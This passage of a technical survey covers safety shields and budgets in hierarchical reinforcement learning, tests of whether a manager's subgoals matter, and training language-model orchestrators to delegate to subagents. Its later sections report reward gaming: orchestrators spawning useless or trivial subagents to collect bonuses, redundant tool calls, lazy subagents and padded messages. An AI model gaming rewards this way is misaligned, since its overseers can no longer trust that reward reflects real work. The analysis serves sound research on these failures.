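where $\dot b$ is the rate at which $b$ changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The safety margin may therefore shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is small. In a simple step-by-step version, the robot might lose at most half its distance from the wall in each step. At 2.5 metres it could then move no more than 1.25 metres, so it would start braking in time.

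In their system, a high-level policy picks a skill for each vehicle, and the vehicle's low-level policy carries it out under barrier constraints. In simulations of many vehicles crossing each other's routes, the system achieved success and safety rates of at least 95%. The mathematical guarantee is stronger, but it depends on a model of how each vehicle moves and on every safe state having a permitted action.

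A manager can send a worker into a state where no action is safe. Suppose it orders the parcel robot into a narrow corridor with one trolley approaching from the front and another following close behind. Braking would satisfy the barrier for the trolley in front, and speeding up would satisfy the one for the trolley behind, but no action satisfies both, so by the time the worker detects the second trolley, its shield has no safe action to choose. The manager could have avoided the problem by making the robot wait outside the corridor.

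In *Scenario-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving Decision Making* (2025), the manager chooses manoeuvres such as a lane change, and a shield stops high-risk actions. The researchers excluded test scenarios that required a lane change in less than 6.5 seconds, because the low-level driver needs time to complete one. The results therefore don't show how well the shield works when the manager orders a lane change too late.

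A shield can also stop the worker from reaching a subgoal without signalling the reason to the manager. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* addresses this by training the manager both to earn reward and to keep shield interventions low. The manager can then learn to avoid subgoals that repeatedly put the worker in danger.

### Dividing a cost budget

A limit on the whole episode applies to all its subgoals combined. Suppose the parcel robot may make ten contacts while it pursues five subgoals. Four of them need one contact each, to push open a swing door, and the other needs four, to cross a cluttered storeroom. The plan needs eight contacts, so the limit allows it, but whether the robot can finish depends on how the manager divides the ten contacts among the subgoals.

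| Rule for dividing ten contacts | Available for the storeroom | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 2 | The worker can't cross the storeroom |
| Shares according to need | 4 | The robot finishes with eight contacts |
| Each subgoal may use whatever is left | 3, if an earlier shortcut has used 7 | The worker can't cross the storeroom |

A manager that is given the number of contacts each subgoal needs can prevent the third outcome by reserving enough contacts for later subgoals. If the storeroom comes last, the later subgoals need seven contacts in total, so the manager can release up to three for the first.

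*Hierarchical Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Planning via Cost Budget Allocation* (Hong and Williams, 2022) studies this problem with a robot that must leave a burning building before it suffers too much damage. The planner could solve each part of the route separately if the parts didn't share a damage limit. Because they do, the limit has to be divided among them. Too small a share makes the route through that part overcautious, while too large a share uses up damage allowance that would have helped more elsewhere. The algorithm starts with a range of possible shares for each part. It repeatedly splits these ranges, calculates upper and lower bounds on the quality of the best plan in each piece, and uses the bounds to search for the best division.

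They also weight the cost of each part by the chance that the robot will need it. If a door is locked 10% of the time and the detour then causes 20 units of damage, the detour uses 2 units of the budget. This is correct for a limit on expected cost, but a robot that finds the door locked still takes all 20 units of damage.

Hong and Williams start with a model of the building, whereas a learning system has to discover the costs. Lu and colleagues explain why this is hard when both levels learn. The manager has to set a limit for each order so that the orders together never exceed the total, and the worker has to perform as well as possible under any limit it might receive. They argue that existing constrained methods can't do either, so they give the worker no limit.

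*Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (2026) shows how a system might learn the manager's half. Its manager chooses a subgoal and then decides how much of the remaining budget to allocate to it, so the manager can never allocate more than is left. That budget is a resource for solving a planning problem. A robot's contacts are harder to control, because the worker may accidentally make more of them than it was allotted.

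The manager also can't enforce a budget alone if it checks the total only at the end of each goal interval. Suppose the interval is ten steps and the robot has made eight of its ten permitted contacts. The manager sends it down a narrow corridor, where it scrapes the wall on every step from the third onwards. The robot exceeds the limit on the fifth step, but the manager doesn't check until after the tenth, when the total is 16. To prevent this without the worker's help, the manager could give an order only when at least ten permitted contacts remained. Since the whole budget is ten, the robot would have to stop for good at the end of the first interval in which it touched anything.

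### Constraints at both levels

Gorbov and colleagues' method, ITES, gives each level its own safety objective. It builds on HRAC, which keeps subgoals within reach of the worker. The manager's training favours subgoals in safe places and penalises those with high expected costs. To train the worker, ITES uses a learned model of the environment to predict the next few steps towards the subgoal, picks one at random and checks whether the agent would be safe there. This check affects how the worker learns, but it doesn't block unsafe actions as a shield would.

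Direct comparisons of the placements are rare, but Gorbov and colleagues ran one in the C-shaped maze, with five training runs per version. Placing safety constraints only at the manager reduced safety costs substantially. Adding them at the worker reduced costs further and made them less variable, because an unconstrained worker could still violate the constraint on its way to a safe subgoal. The only hazards in this maze are fixed walls, which a manager can take into account in advance. Constraints at the worker would probably matter more with moving hazards.

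On three long tasks, ITES stayed within the average limit and succeeded more often than any single-level method:

| Task | Cost limit | ITES's average cost | ITES's success rate | Best single-level success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a C-shaped maze | 25 | 15.2 | 88% | 38% |
| Ant in a W-shaped maze | 200 | 183 | 35% | 5% |
| Robot arm pushing an object | 25 | 12.8 | 42% | 5% |

In the C-shaped maze, the best single-level method had an average cost of 83.6, far above the limit of 25. ITES averaged 15.2, with a reported spread of 17.3. If that spread is a standard deviation, some ITES results must have exceeded the limit, because costs between 0 and 25 with that average can't vary that much.

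Gorbov and colleagues also compared ITES with Safe HIRO, which has a shield for the worker but doesn't select safe subgoals. The task was to drive a car quickly down a straight track without getting too close to the walls or going too fast. ITES earned a reward of 750 to Safe HIRO's 216, but Safe HIRO did better on the benchmark's safety measure, −480 to −229, where lower is safer. The methods differ in their cost signals as well as in where they place safety constraints. Safe HIRO needed a signal that included the distance to the walls, whereas ITES could learn from one that only indicated violations.

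In *Multi-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Unified Behavior and Control of Autonomous Driving*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) use a manager that plans the car's path once a second and a worker that sets the steering and acceleration ten times a second. They add a way for the worker's level to trigger a new plan before the next scheduled one.

1. If the manager's preferred path is too risky, the system replaces it with the best path below a risk threshold, or with the least risky one if none is below it.
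2. If the risk is too high at one of the worker's steps, the system chooses an action between the worker's own and that of a cautious conventional controller.
3. If the manager's path had seemed safe and the risk rises above the threshold partway through, the interval ends and the manager plans again.

The third rule limits the damage from a manager that checks only at fixed intervals. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also recommends letting events trigger the manager's decisions in robotics.

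With all three rules, the collision rate in simulated highway traffic fell from 0.07% to 0.03%, while the average speed fell only slightly, from 12.68 to 12.61 metres per second. On recorded traffic from real roads, the collision rate fell from 0.05% to 0.02%. These rates can't be shares of the 100 test episodes, since a single collision would then count as 1%, so they aren't comparable with Huang's. The total reward rose from 84.99 to 89.14, but the reward includes penalties for collisions and measured risk, so part of this gain reflects the same safety improvement. Jin and colleagues switched on the rules together, so the results don't show how much each level contributed.

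Other recent systems also combine a learned high-level policy with separate protection during execution. *Prescribed Performance Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Roundabout Navigation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) puts a correcting layer beside the driving policy and its controller. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, uses a shield for a power grid. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) combines a constrained decision process with a shield, but some collisions still occurred. It suggests also adding collision constraints to the low-level controller, which would require more computation while the car is driving.

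## Testing whether the manager's subgoals do any work

A hierarchy's score does not show how much its manager contributed. If the parcel robot completes 90% of its deliveries, the manager may be choosing good waypoints. But the worker may have learned the routes itself and stopped responding to waypoints, or the waypoints may have helped only early in training, by sending the robot to places it had never visited. A designer can separate these cases with five tests:

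1. Train a single-level agent with the same amount of computation and an equally good way of exploring.
2. Replace the manager's subgoals with random ones, a constant one, or ones from a perfect planner.
3. Hold one subgoal fixed and watch what the worker does.
4. Turn the subgoals into images and compare them with the states the agent reaches.
5. Train a new worker and put it under the old manager.

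Tests 2 to 4 can use the trained system as it stands, so they are usually the cheapest to run.

### Single-level agents with the same advantages

Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO's advantages one at a time on four robot tasks and traced most of hierarchy's benefit to exploration. They began with the goal interval, which sets both how many steps of reward go into each of the manager's training examples and how long each subgoal lasts while the agent gathers experience. Cutting the training interval to one step seriously hurt performance on two tasks, but making it longer than a few steps brought no clear gain. Changing the subgoal at every step of exploration tended to lower success on three tasks, though the agent often still made some progress.

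The single-level agent that learned from the hierarchy's experience matched the hierarchy on every task except the maze. Only 30% of its training data came from that experience, and the rest came from its own. Single-level agents that summed rewards over several steps but trained only on their own data made almost no progress, so the improvement came from the hierarchy's data.

Two further methods had no manager. Explore & Exploit trained one single-level agent to earn the task reward and another to reach random positions. At regular intervals, it chose at random which agent would act next, with a 20% chance of picking the second. Switching Ensemble trained five agents on the task reward and switched between them at random. Each method roughly matched HIRO on three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit fell short on the task where the robot had to push a block through a maze, and Switching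 Ensemble on the one where the robot had to push an obstacle aside. Explore & Exploit's goals were random, so on the three tasks where it roughly matched HIRO, that performance didn't require a trained manager to choose subgoals.

These results cover one kind of robot, with map coordinates set as goals at fixed intervals, and they don't test transfer to new tasks. Merging the separate policies into one network lowered success for both HIRO and the single-level agents it was compared with, so a fair comparison needs to give the single-level agents separate networks too.

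Hafner and colleagues compared Director with Plan2Explore, a single-level agent, giving both exploration bonuses the same weight. In a game where the agent must step on coloured pads in the right order, Plan2Explore did well with three pads, earned some reward with four and failed completely with six. Director learned every version. In the smallest ant maze, Plan2Explore often flipped the robot over. The cause may be exploring one action at a time rather than lacking subgoals, because Director also did worse in the ant maze when its worker received an exploration bonus. A single-level agent that explores in longer stretches would be a stronger baseline.

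*Going Beyond State-Reaching* (2026) also included a single-level agent with a novelty bonus. The added exploration helped it beat a plain single-level agent, but the hierarchy beat both in all three test domains. The definition of a subgoal also affected performance. This hierarchy's subgoals covered a few relevant features, and it did better than another hierarchy that counted a subgoal as reached only if almost the whole image matched.

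Zhou and Kao (2025), in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, studied HIQL, a hierarchical method that learns from recorded data and so does no exploring. In the largest ant maze, HIQL succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 16% for the best standard single-level method. They then trained a single-level agent, SAW, to imitate a worker that pursues nearby states, giving more weight to states on a good route to the final goal. SAW uses no subgoals once trained, yet it succeeded 73% of the time in the same maze and was never more than three percentage points behind HIQL on 20 datasets. On these tasks, subgoals were valuable during training, but the trained agent didn't need a manager.

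*Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) uses one network to produce a chain of subgoals and then an action, so the researchers could remove the subgoals and change little else. Without subgoals, the agent did poorly in the two larger ant mazes. On two robot-arm tasks, one subgoal worked best, and adding more made the results worse.

### Replacing the manager's subgoals

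A simple test is to replace the manager's current waypoints for the parcel robot with ones it set at other times, which look ordinary but don't fit the situation. If the robot delivers just as many parcels, the manager's choices don't matter to the trained system. The designer should also count steps. In *Hierarchical Entity-centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion* (2026), for example, subgoals picked at random from a trained generator sometimes led to similar success rates, but the agent took longer to reach its goals.

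One way to test the manager's subgoals is to replace them with a constant, such as the final goal. In *Where to Touch, How to Contact* (2026), the manager chooses where a robot should touch an object and where to move it next. When the researchers removed the intermediate positions, so that the lower level always pushed the object straight toward the final target, success fell from 100% to about 21%.

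Wrong subgoals can be worse than none. In *SCOPE*, Lu, Seshadri and Suleman (2025) trained a manager and worker to play a text-based crafting game, in which subgoals list the items to collect. The pair succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 28% for a single-level agent with the worker's architecture and training. When the researchers swapped a quarter of the item names in the subgoals for other names and trained the system again, success fell to 9%. It fell to 2% when they swapped every name. The subgoals clearly influenced the worker, since a worker that ignored them should have done about as well as the single-level agent.

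SCOPE also shows the value of a manager that can change its plan. With hand-designed subgoals, the trained manager and worker succeeded 58% of the time. When the worker instead followed a fixed list of achievable subgoals, it succeeded 24% of the time, because nothing adjusted the list after a mistake.

Comparing learned subgoals with random ones is harder to interpret when the learned ones do harm. *When to Re-Plan* (Chadha, 2026) added a manager to a small puzzle-solving model. The manager issues a direction, and the training loss rewards the worker for moving its internal state that way. The model's prediction loss, where lower is better, was 1.227 without a manager, 1.230 with random directions and 1.327 with learned ones. The learned directions therefore had an effect, but they made the predictions worse. This test used one run per version, and the weight on following directions was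 twice the best value. In a separate set of runs at the best weight, learned directions reduced the loss, but those runs had no random control, so the improvement can't be credited to the manager's choices.

Giving the worker perfect subgoals tests the opposite possibility, that the worker is capable but the manager is poor. In *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) kept HIQL's worker and replaced its manager with a planner that always named the next maze cell on the shortest route. Success, which had been under 20% in many of the eight mazes, rose to around 90%. The researchers traced the problem to the manager's value estimates. Values should rise steadily along a good route, but far from the goal they often fell, so training could push the manager away from a good subgoal.

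Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, ran a similar test on a robot that pushes a block to a target position. They added a manager to an existing single-level planner without changing the planner itself. For targets 50 steps away, the success rates were:

| Source of the subgoals | Success |
|---|---|
| None (the original planner) | 52.7% |
| The manager's unrestricted search | 38.7% |
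| A search close to recorded behaviour | 48.7% |
| The same restricted search, with one plan kept for the whole episode | 64.0% |
| True future states from a recording | 73.3% |

The lower level could follow good subgoals, but the manager's subgoals were so poor that the system performed worse than it did without a manager. The manager's search had exploited errors in its predictive model. It found plans that the model predicted would end almost exactly at the target, but their first subgoals were a poor guide to where the block could go next.

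If the worker fails even with perfect subgoals, the problem is in the worker or the goal space. Hyeon and colleagues distinguished between these two causes by changing how they encoded the goals.

### Watching the worker and looking at its goals

Vezhnevets and colleagues tested what individual goals did in Feudal Networks. They recorded the manager's goals during a game of Seaquest, picked one and gave it to the worker for a whole episode, then averaged the frames to map where the submarine spent its time. Different goals kept the submarine in different areas, and one made it surface for air. In a three-dimensional water maze, they held random goals fixed for 200 steps each, and the agent took different paths from the same starting point.

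A worker can respond to its goals without carrying them out. To check for this, the designer can fix the goal "six metres east" and start the parcel robot in ten different places. If the robot ends up east of where it started each time, it is following the goal. If it turns left each time, the goal has become a private code for turning left between manager and worker.

When goals are learned codes, decoding them into images makes it possible to compare them with the states the worker reaches. In one ant maze, Director's decoded goals showed a wall in the middle of the maze, then the reward object, and then the wall behind that object, which led the robot to step onto the object. Later in training, as the worker improved, the manager used fewer intermediate goals. A sensible image is weak evidence on its own, because the worker may ignore the goal and a still picture leaves out details such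 as speed. Caselli and colleagues put decoded subgoals beside the states the robot reached while pursuing them. The unrestricted manager's subgoals were blurred and didn't match positions the block could reach, which was consistent with the success rates.

### A new worker under the old manager

A manager's subgoals should still work for a worker it wasn't trained with. To test this, the designer freezes the manager, trains a new worker on the subgoal reward alone and measures the new pair's task reward. If the new worker reaches its subgoals as often as the old one but the pair earns less task reward, the old worker was contributing something that the subgoals don't describe. If the new worker reaches fewer subgoals, the result is harder to interpret, because the manager may have adapted to the old worker's abilities.

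The transfer test on Feudal Networks comes close to this. Agents trained to repeat each action four times had to start choosing an action at every step. Vezhnevets and colleagues found that, after further training, the transferred agents did better than every rival, including Feudal Networks agents trained from scratch without repeated actions. This suggests that what the manager had learned didn't depend on the exact timing of the worker's actions. But the worker also kept its old parameters, and both levels continued to learn, so the result doesn't isolate the manager's contribution.

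Lu and colleagues tested less-trained versions of SCOPE's worker and found that small gains in subgoal success produced larger gains in task success. For example, if a task needs ten subgoals in a row, increasing the success rate per subgoal from 90% to 95% raises the chance of finishing from 35% to 60%. However, these workers came from the same training run, so they could share any private signals.

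### When reaching the subgoal predicts nothing

A designer may already have a log of which subgoals the worker reached and whether the task advanced. Suppose the parcel robot's log covers 100 intervals:

| Waypoint | Intervals | Intervals that advanced the delivery | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| Missed | 20 | 10 | 50% |

The worker reaches 80% of its waypoints, but it is no more likely to make progress on the delivery when it reaches one than when it misses. The manager may be choosing waypoints that are unrelated to the delivery.

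The log doesn't prove this, because the manager may set different waypoints in different situations. The same 100 intervals could divide like this:

| Waypoint | Progress when reached | Progress when missed |
|---|---|---|
| Far away | 16 of 20 (80%) | 10 of 16 (63%) |
| Nearby | 24 of 60 (40%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |

In both rows, the robot tends to make more progress when it reaches the waypoint. The overall figures don't show this because most of the missed waypoints were far away, where the robot often makes progress even if it falls short. A missed waypoint can also help by sending the robot in the right direction. With only 20 misses, chance alone could hide a true difference of about 25 percentage points.

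To settle the question, the designer would replace the manager's waypoint at the start of randomly chosen intervals with one about as far away, taken from another interval, and change nothing else. If the delivery still advances in half of those intervals, the manager's choices aren't helping with immediate progress, but if it advances in only 20%, they are. The designer should also compare completed deliveries, since the benefit of a trip to the charger comes later. This experiment can answer the question when the log can't because chance, rather than the situation, decides which intervals get the manager's own waypoint. The experiment tests only whether the trained robot depends on the manager's choices, and a single-level agent might still have learned the task without them.

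### From symptom to fault

| Symptom | Likely fault | Test that tells faults apart |
|---|---|---|
| High subgoal reward but few deliveries | Useless subgoals, or a worker that exploits its reward | Supply perfect subgoals. Deliveries recover if the manager was at fault, but not if the worker still stops behind walls. |
| Low subgoal reward and few deliveries | Subgoals out of reach, or a weak worker | Supply perfect subgoals that are close by. A weak worker still misses them. |
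| Failure even with perfect subgoals | A weak worker, or a goal space that omits something it needs | Retrain the worker with more detailed goals. |
| Many deliveries, even with random subgoals | A worker that ignores its manager, or a task that doesn't need one | Hold different subgoals fixed and see whether the worker's actions change. |
| The same behaviour under every fixed subgoal | Goal-space collapse, or a worker that ignores distinct goals | Encode clearly different states and measure the distances between their codes. |
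| A new worker reaches its subgoals but makes few deliveries | Private signals, or an old worker that solved part of the task itself | Hold subgoals fixed for the old worker and compare its behaviour with what they ask. |

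## Training language models to delegate to subagents

A language model can also act as a manager, giving subgoals to other copies of itself as text. If a user asks it to compare the safety records of 50 airlines, it can write an instruction for each airline and give each instruction to a different copy. The model that delegates is the *orchestrator*, and a copy that carries out one part of the task is a *subagent*.

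Developers have trained such systems in three ways. *HiPER* trains one model to write the subgoals and carry them out. In Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in early 2026, only the orchestrator learns to delegate. In SCOPE, the text-based crafting system by Lu and colleagues, both levels learn.

| Arrangement | What the subgoal is | Who learns | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|---|
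| One model plans and acts | A short text the model writes for itself | The one model | Success at the task |
| Trained orchestrator, fixed subagents | An instruction to a new subagent | The orchestrator | Success at the task, plus temporary bonuses for delegating |
| Both levels learn | A list of items to collect | Manager and worker | Success at the task for the manager, reaching subgoals for the worker |

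Only SCOPE follows reward hiding. HiPER has no subgoal reward at all, and Moonshot's subagents don't learn from the work they are given.

### One model that plans and acts

At every turn, HiPER's model writes KEEP or SWITCH, then the current subgoal, then an action. After KEEP it copies the previous subgoal, and after SWITCH it writes a new one. In a household task such as "clean some cup and put it in the cabinet", its first subgoal might be to find a cup, and it might keep that subgoal for several turns.

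The task reward trains all three decisions, but HiPER computes credit for each separately. Suppose the model's estimated chance of success is 0.50 when it chooses the subgoal "clean the cup" and 0.70 four turns later, when it chooses the next subgoal. Ignoring discounting, the choice of "clean the cup" receives a credit of 0.20. If the estimates at the four turns are 0.50, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.65, the four actions receive 0.05, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.05. The second action, perhaps a walk to the wrong room, receives negative credit even though the subgoal as a whole helped.

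The credit for keeping or switching is

$$(q - \beta)\,\big(V_{\text{high}}(s) - V_{\text{low}}(s, o)\big)$$

where $q$ is 1 for SWITCH and 0 for KEEP, $\beta$ is the probability of switching, $V_{\text{high}}$ is the expected return from writing a new subgoal, and $V_{\text{low}}$ is the expected return from continuing with the old subgoal $o$. If a new subgoal is worth 0.6, the old one 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.3, switching earns 0.07 and keeping earns −0.03.

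This resembles the rule that made option-critic's options degenerate, except that $V_{\text{high}}$ is the average value of the subgoals the model is likely to write, not the value of the best one. Continuing can therefore be worth more than switching, so the rule doesn't push the model towards switching everywhere.

HiPER outperformed the best single-level method on two standard tests, each with three training runs. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it completed 97.4% of household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and 83.3% of shopping tasks in WebShop, a simulated online store. The single-level method completed 90.8% and 75.2%. The advantage was larger on ALFWorld tasks that involved finding and placing two objects, where HiPER succeeded 95.5% of the time and the single-level method 79.2%. During training, the model switched subgoals often at first and then less often. The paper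 interprets this as evidence that the model avoided both constant switching and never switching.

### Subgoals that last one turn

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) later found that smaller models do not settle down in this way. They trained HiPER on a model with 0.6 billion parameters. By the end of training, on 55% of turns in ALFWorld and 60% in WebShop, the model was replacing a subgoal that had lasted only one turn and so had guided only one action.

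Their remedy, STAC, penalises a switch when the subgoal has lasted fewer than two turns, and also discourages the model from keeping one for more than about eight. The penalties change only the credit for the words KEEP and SWITCH, not the task reward or the credit for subgoals and actions. HiPER rescales the keep-or-switch credit to a standard deviation of 1 before the penalties apply, so a penalty of 0.1 has the same relative size whatever the units of the task reward. The relative size of the deliberation cost for switching options did depend on those units.

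With STAC, the share of turns with a premature switch fell to 7% in ALFWorld and 15% in WebShop. The model also held on to stale subgoals less often, so the penalties hadn't merely exchanged one fault for the other. Subgoals lasted 4.0 and 2.9 turns on average. The success rates, taken from each run's best point in training, were:

| Model and test | Best single-level method | HiPER | HiPER with STAC |
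|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, ALFWorld | 59.1% | 83.3% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, WebShop | 51.3% | 61.4% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, ALFWorld | 12.5% | 28.6% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, WebShop | 1.6% | 1.8% | 17.6% |

Each figure averages three runs, and the 95% confidence interval for the 8-point gain in the first row is 0.2 to 16 points. One HiPER run ended with only 1.6% of its outputs in the required format, so some of STAC's advantage may come from preventing malformed output rather than from making subgoals last.

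HiPER beat the best single-level method by 24 points in the first row, even though most of its subgoals were short-lived. This may be because HiPER assigns credit to each decision separately, or because writing down an aim before acting helps a model. Liu and Jing found a similar result in the four-rooms environment, where extra options helped even when none could last longer than one step.

### How Moonshot trained an orchestrator

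*Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes parallel-agent reinforcement learning, in which an orchestrator can create subagents, give each a task and run them at the same time. The subagents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model. Training treats what they send back as observations, much like search results, and updates only the orchestrator.

Moonshot froze the subagents partly because the final result is poor evidence of how well any one of them performed. A subagent may make mistakes even when the final answer is correct, or do good work when it is wrong. Training both levels together can also be unstable. Freezing the subagents removes the usual cause of non-stationarity, but some non-stationarity remained here because Moonshot started with small subagents and later switched to larger ones.

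The orchestrator's reward is

$$r_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}}$$

The first term measures the quality of the final result. The second rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, and the third for the share of subtasks they finish.

The parallel bonus is meant to prevent *serial collapse*, in which the orchestrator does everything itself. The orchestrator's first attempts at dividing a task score worse than working alone, so without a bonus it may stop delegating before it has learned how. But the bonus can cause *spurious parallelism*, in which the orchestrator creates many subagents without dividing the task usefully. The finish bonus is meant to discourage that.

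Suppose an orchestrator scores 0.70 by working alone. If it creates a crowd of useless subagents, they distract it and its score drops to 0.65, but it collects the full parallel bonus of 1. Its total is then $0.65 + \lambda_1$, so any $\lambda_1$ above 0.05 makes the useless subagents worthwhile. With $\lambda_1 = 0.1$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.2$, five strategies compare as follows:

| Strategy | Task score | Subtasks finished | Total with bonuses | Total without |
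|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 0.70 | None set | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Set vague subtasks that mostly fail | 0.65 | 20% | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Set trivial subtasks | 0.65 | 100% | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Divide the task sensibly, before practice | 0.62 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Divide the task sensibly, after practice | 0.80 | 90% | 1.08 | 0.80 |

The finish bonus makes sensible subtasks score higher than vague ones, but trivial subtasks still score higher than sensible ones until the orchestrator has had some training. CHER's manager could likewise gain by setting very easy goals.

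Moonshot therefore reduces both weights to zero over the course of training. A bonus for creating subagents isn't potential-based, so it can change which policy is best until its weight reaches zero. But in the example, if the bonuses disappear before sensible delegation scores more than 0.70, the orchestrator goes back to working alone. Zhang (2026) surveyed 84 works in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, noting that Moonshot hasn't disclosed its schedule and finding no principled way of setting one in any of the others.

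Moonshot also limits time in a way that favours useful division. It counts *critical steps*, which at each stage are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent:

$$\sum_t \Big(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\Big)$$

If 60 steps of work go to three subagents as 40, 10 and 10, the stage takes 41 critical steps, 40 by the slowest subagent and one by the orchestrator. An even split takes 21. Useless subagents don't reduce this number, but they don't raise it if they finish before the slowest one, so the limit on critical steps doesn't discourage the wasted computation. Many of the training tasks, such as searches across many sources, were also too long for one agent to finish within its budget, and the prompts never included an instruction to delegate.

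Accuracy and the number of subagents working at once both rose during training. On broad searches, delegation was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent and raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 72.8% to 79.0%. Zhang points out that Moonshot published too little detail, including on ablations, for others to reproduce the method. It is therefore unclear how much each bonus contributed.

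Kimi K2.5 did less well in an outside test, *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which compared ten models as orchestrators. Each model had the same choice of subagents and could not use tools or answer by itself. Kimi ran the most subagents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. Kimi came second on two tasks that depended on delegating to the right subagent, but over all eight tasks it averaged 32.8 points, ninth of the ten, while GPT-5.4 came first with 50.5. The rules differed from those Kimi had trained under, which may have lowered its scores. Still, the number of subagents at work is a poor measure of how well a model delegates.

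### Which part of the plan deserves the credit

*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (Yuan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) also trains an orchestrator over fixed subagents, but with a different reward. The orchestrator has 4 billion parameters and directs larger models. It can earn up to 1 point each for a correct answer, the right format, variety and economy. Variety means making enough parallel calls and using enough different tools. A wrong answer with full marks for everything else earns 3 points. So does a correct answer with full marks for format and economy, if the orchestrator used only one tool and made no parallel calls. On a hard problem, variety may be much easier to achieve than a correct answer.

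A single total also doesn't show which part of a plan was responsible for it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLATOR*, address this by changing one part and running the plan again. Their orchestrator writes a plan that lists each agent's duty, the size of its model and whose results it receives. During training, the system makes one of three edits:

- remove a link between two agents
- replace a specific duty with a generic one
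- move an agent to a smaller model.

It then credits the difference in reward to the words that describe that part of the plan.

Suppose a plan with a researcher, a writer and a reviewer gets a reward of 1.00. Removing the link from researcher to writer lowers the reward to 0.40, so training makes the orchestrator more likely to include that link. Using a smaller model for the reviewer raises the reward to 1.05, because the answer is still right and costs less, so training favours the smaller model.

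This is the language-model version of replacing a manager's subgoal to see whether it mattered. It requires extra runs, so Chen and colleagues test only a sample of edits. Changing one part at a time can also mislead. If two researchers send the writer the same fact, removing either link changes nothing, so both look useless even though the writer needs one of them. COLLATOR had the best average among the multi-agent methods compared, but the six test sets contained fairly short questions and coding problems, which take little compute to rerun. Repeating a plan with 1,500 tool calls would take much more.

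### Training both levels

SCOPE trains the worker before the manager so that the two don't disturb each other's learning. A large language model first writes two short programs, one that divides recorded games into subgoals and one that checks whether the player has reached a subgoal. The worker then learns from its successful attempts, with more weight on each step of a shorter attempt. Once the worker is finished, the manager trains in a simulation that includes it. If the worker can't reach a subgoal in time, the simulation returns to where it started, and the manager learns to choose a different subgoal. The two networks have 11 million parameters in total, which is tiny by the standards of language models.

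Training large models together is harder. Many systems use GRPO, which makes several attempts at a task and gives each one credit according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Zhang reports that this becomes unstable with several agents, and that a method called Dr. MAS fixes the problem by comparing each agent's rewards only with its own average. This could help if, for example, an orchestrator calls a specialist only when an attempt is going badly. Suppose all attempts average 0.6, but those with the specialist average 0.3. If the specialist raises the result of one attempt to 0.4, that is better than usual for that agent, but GRPO would give it negative credit because 0.4 is below the group's average.

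The subagents' reward also varies between systems. Zhang describes Context-Folding, in which a model branches off to do a subtask and returns with a summary. Each branch receives roughly the reward for the whole task, adjusted by up to 0.2 for whether it stayed within its subtask. This is close to the mixed reward in Feudal Networks, with most of the weight on the whole task.

### What goes wrong in trained teams

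Reports of serial collapse rarely include measurements. Moonshot calls it common but doesn't give a frequency. *Evolving Agent Teams (2026)* describes a related case in a system that improves computer code. Agents could create a partner, but one version never did. The system's designers then had a supervisor assign two agents directly, and the score rose from 0.34 to 0.49. One agent found only that its approach didn't work, so the gain came from the other, which no longer had to try that approach itself.

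Zhang's survey describes other failures. Subagents that share a reward can do almost nothing and still receive it, like the lazy agents in robot teams. One remedy, SHARP, gives each agent credit based on its *Shapley value*, which is the difference the agent makes when it joins the others, averaged over every order in which the agents could join. The orchestrator may also send nearly all the work to one subagent that happened to do slightly better early on, much as one option can take over a task.

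Rewarding successful tool calls leads to redundant calls. If a right answer earns 1 point and each successful call earns 0.05, then 30 pointless searches earn more than solving the problem. Some systems reward tool use only when the final answer is right. That removes the incentive to search instead of solving, but a right answer reached with 30 calls could still earn more than one reached with three, unless calls also carry a penalty or the bonus is capped. Similarly, agents whose reward depends on a judge's score for each message can earn more by writing longer messages.

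Zhang found no method that explicitly trains an orchestrator to decide when to stop the whole task. Most systems stop at a fixed limit or when the answer passes an outside check.

### How far the comparison with feudal learning goes

Several problems from earlier hierarchical reinforcement learning recur when language models are trained to delegate. The model can learn to maximise bonuses for delegating instead of doing the task, a single final score gives little information about which agent helped, and the hierarchy can collapse to one agent or to subgoals that last only a turn. The solutions are also familiar, and include freezing the workers, penalising switching and assigning credit using the manager's value estimates.

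A language-model orchestrator can give its subagents goals they understand before they are trained to work together. For example, a subagent that has never worked with the orchestrator can act on "Find the airline's accident reports since 2015". This is a much better starting point than in Feudal Networks, where a goal had no meaning until the worker learned to follow it, and a learned goal space could collapse.

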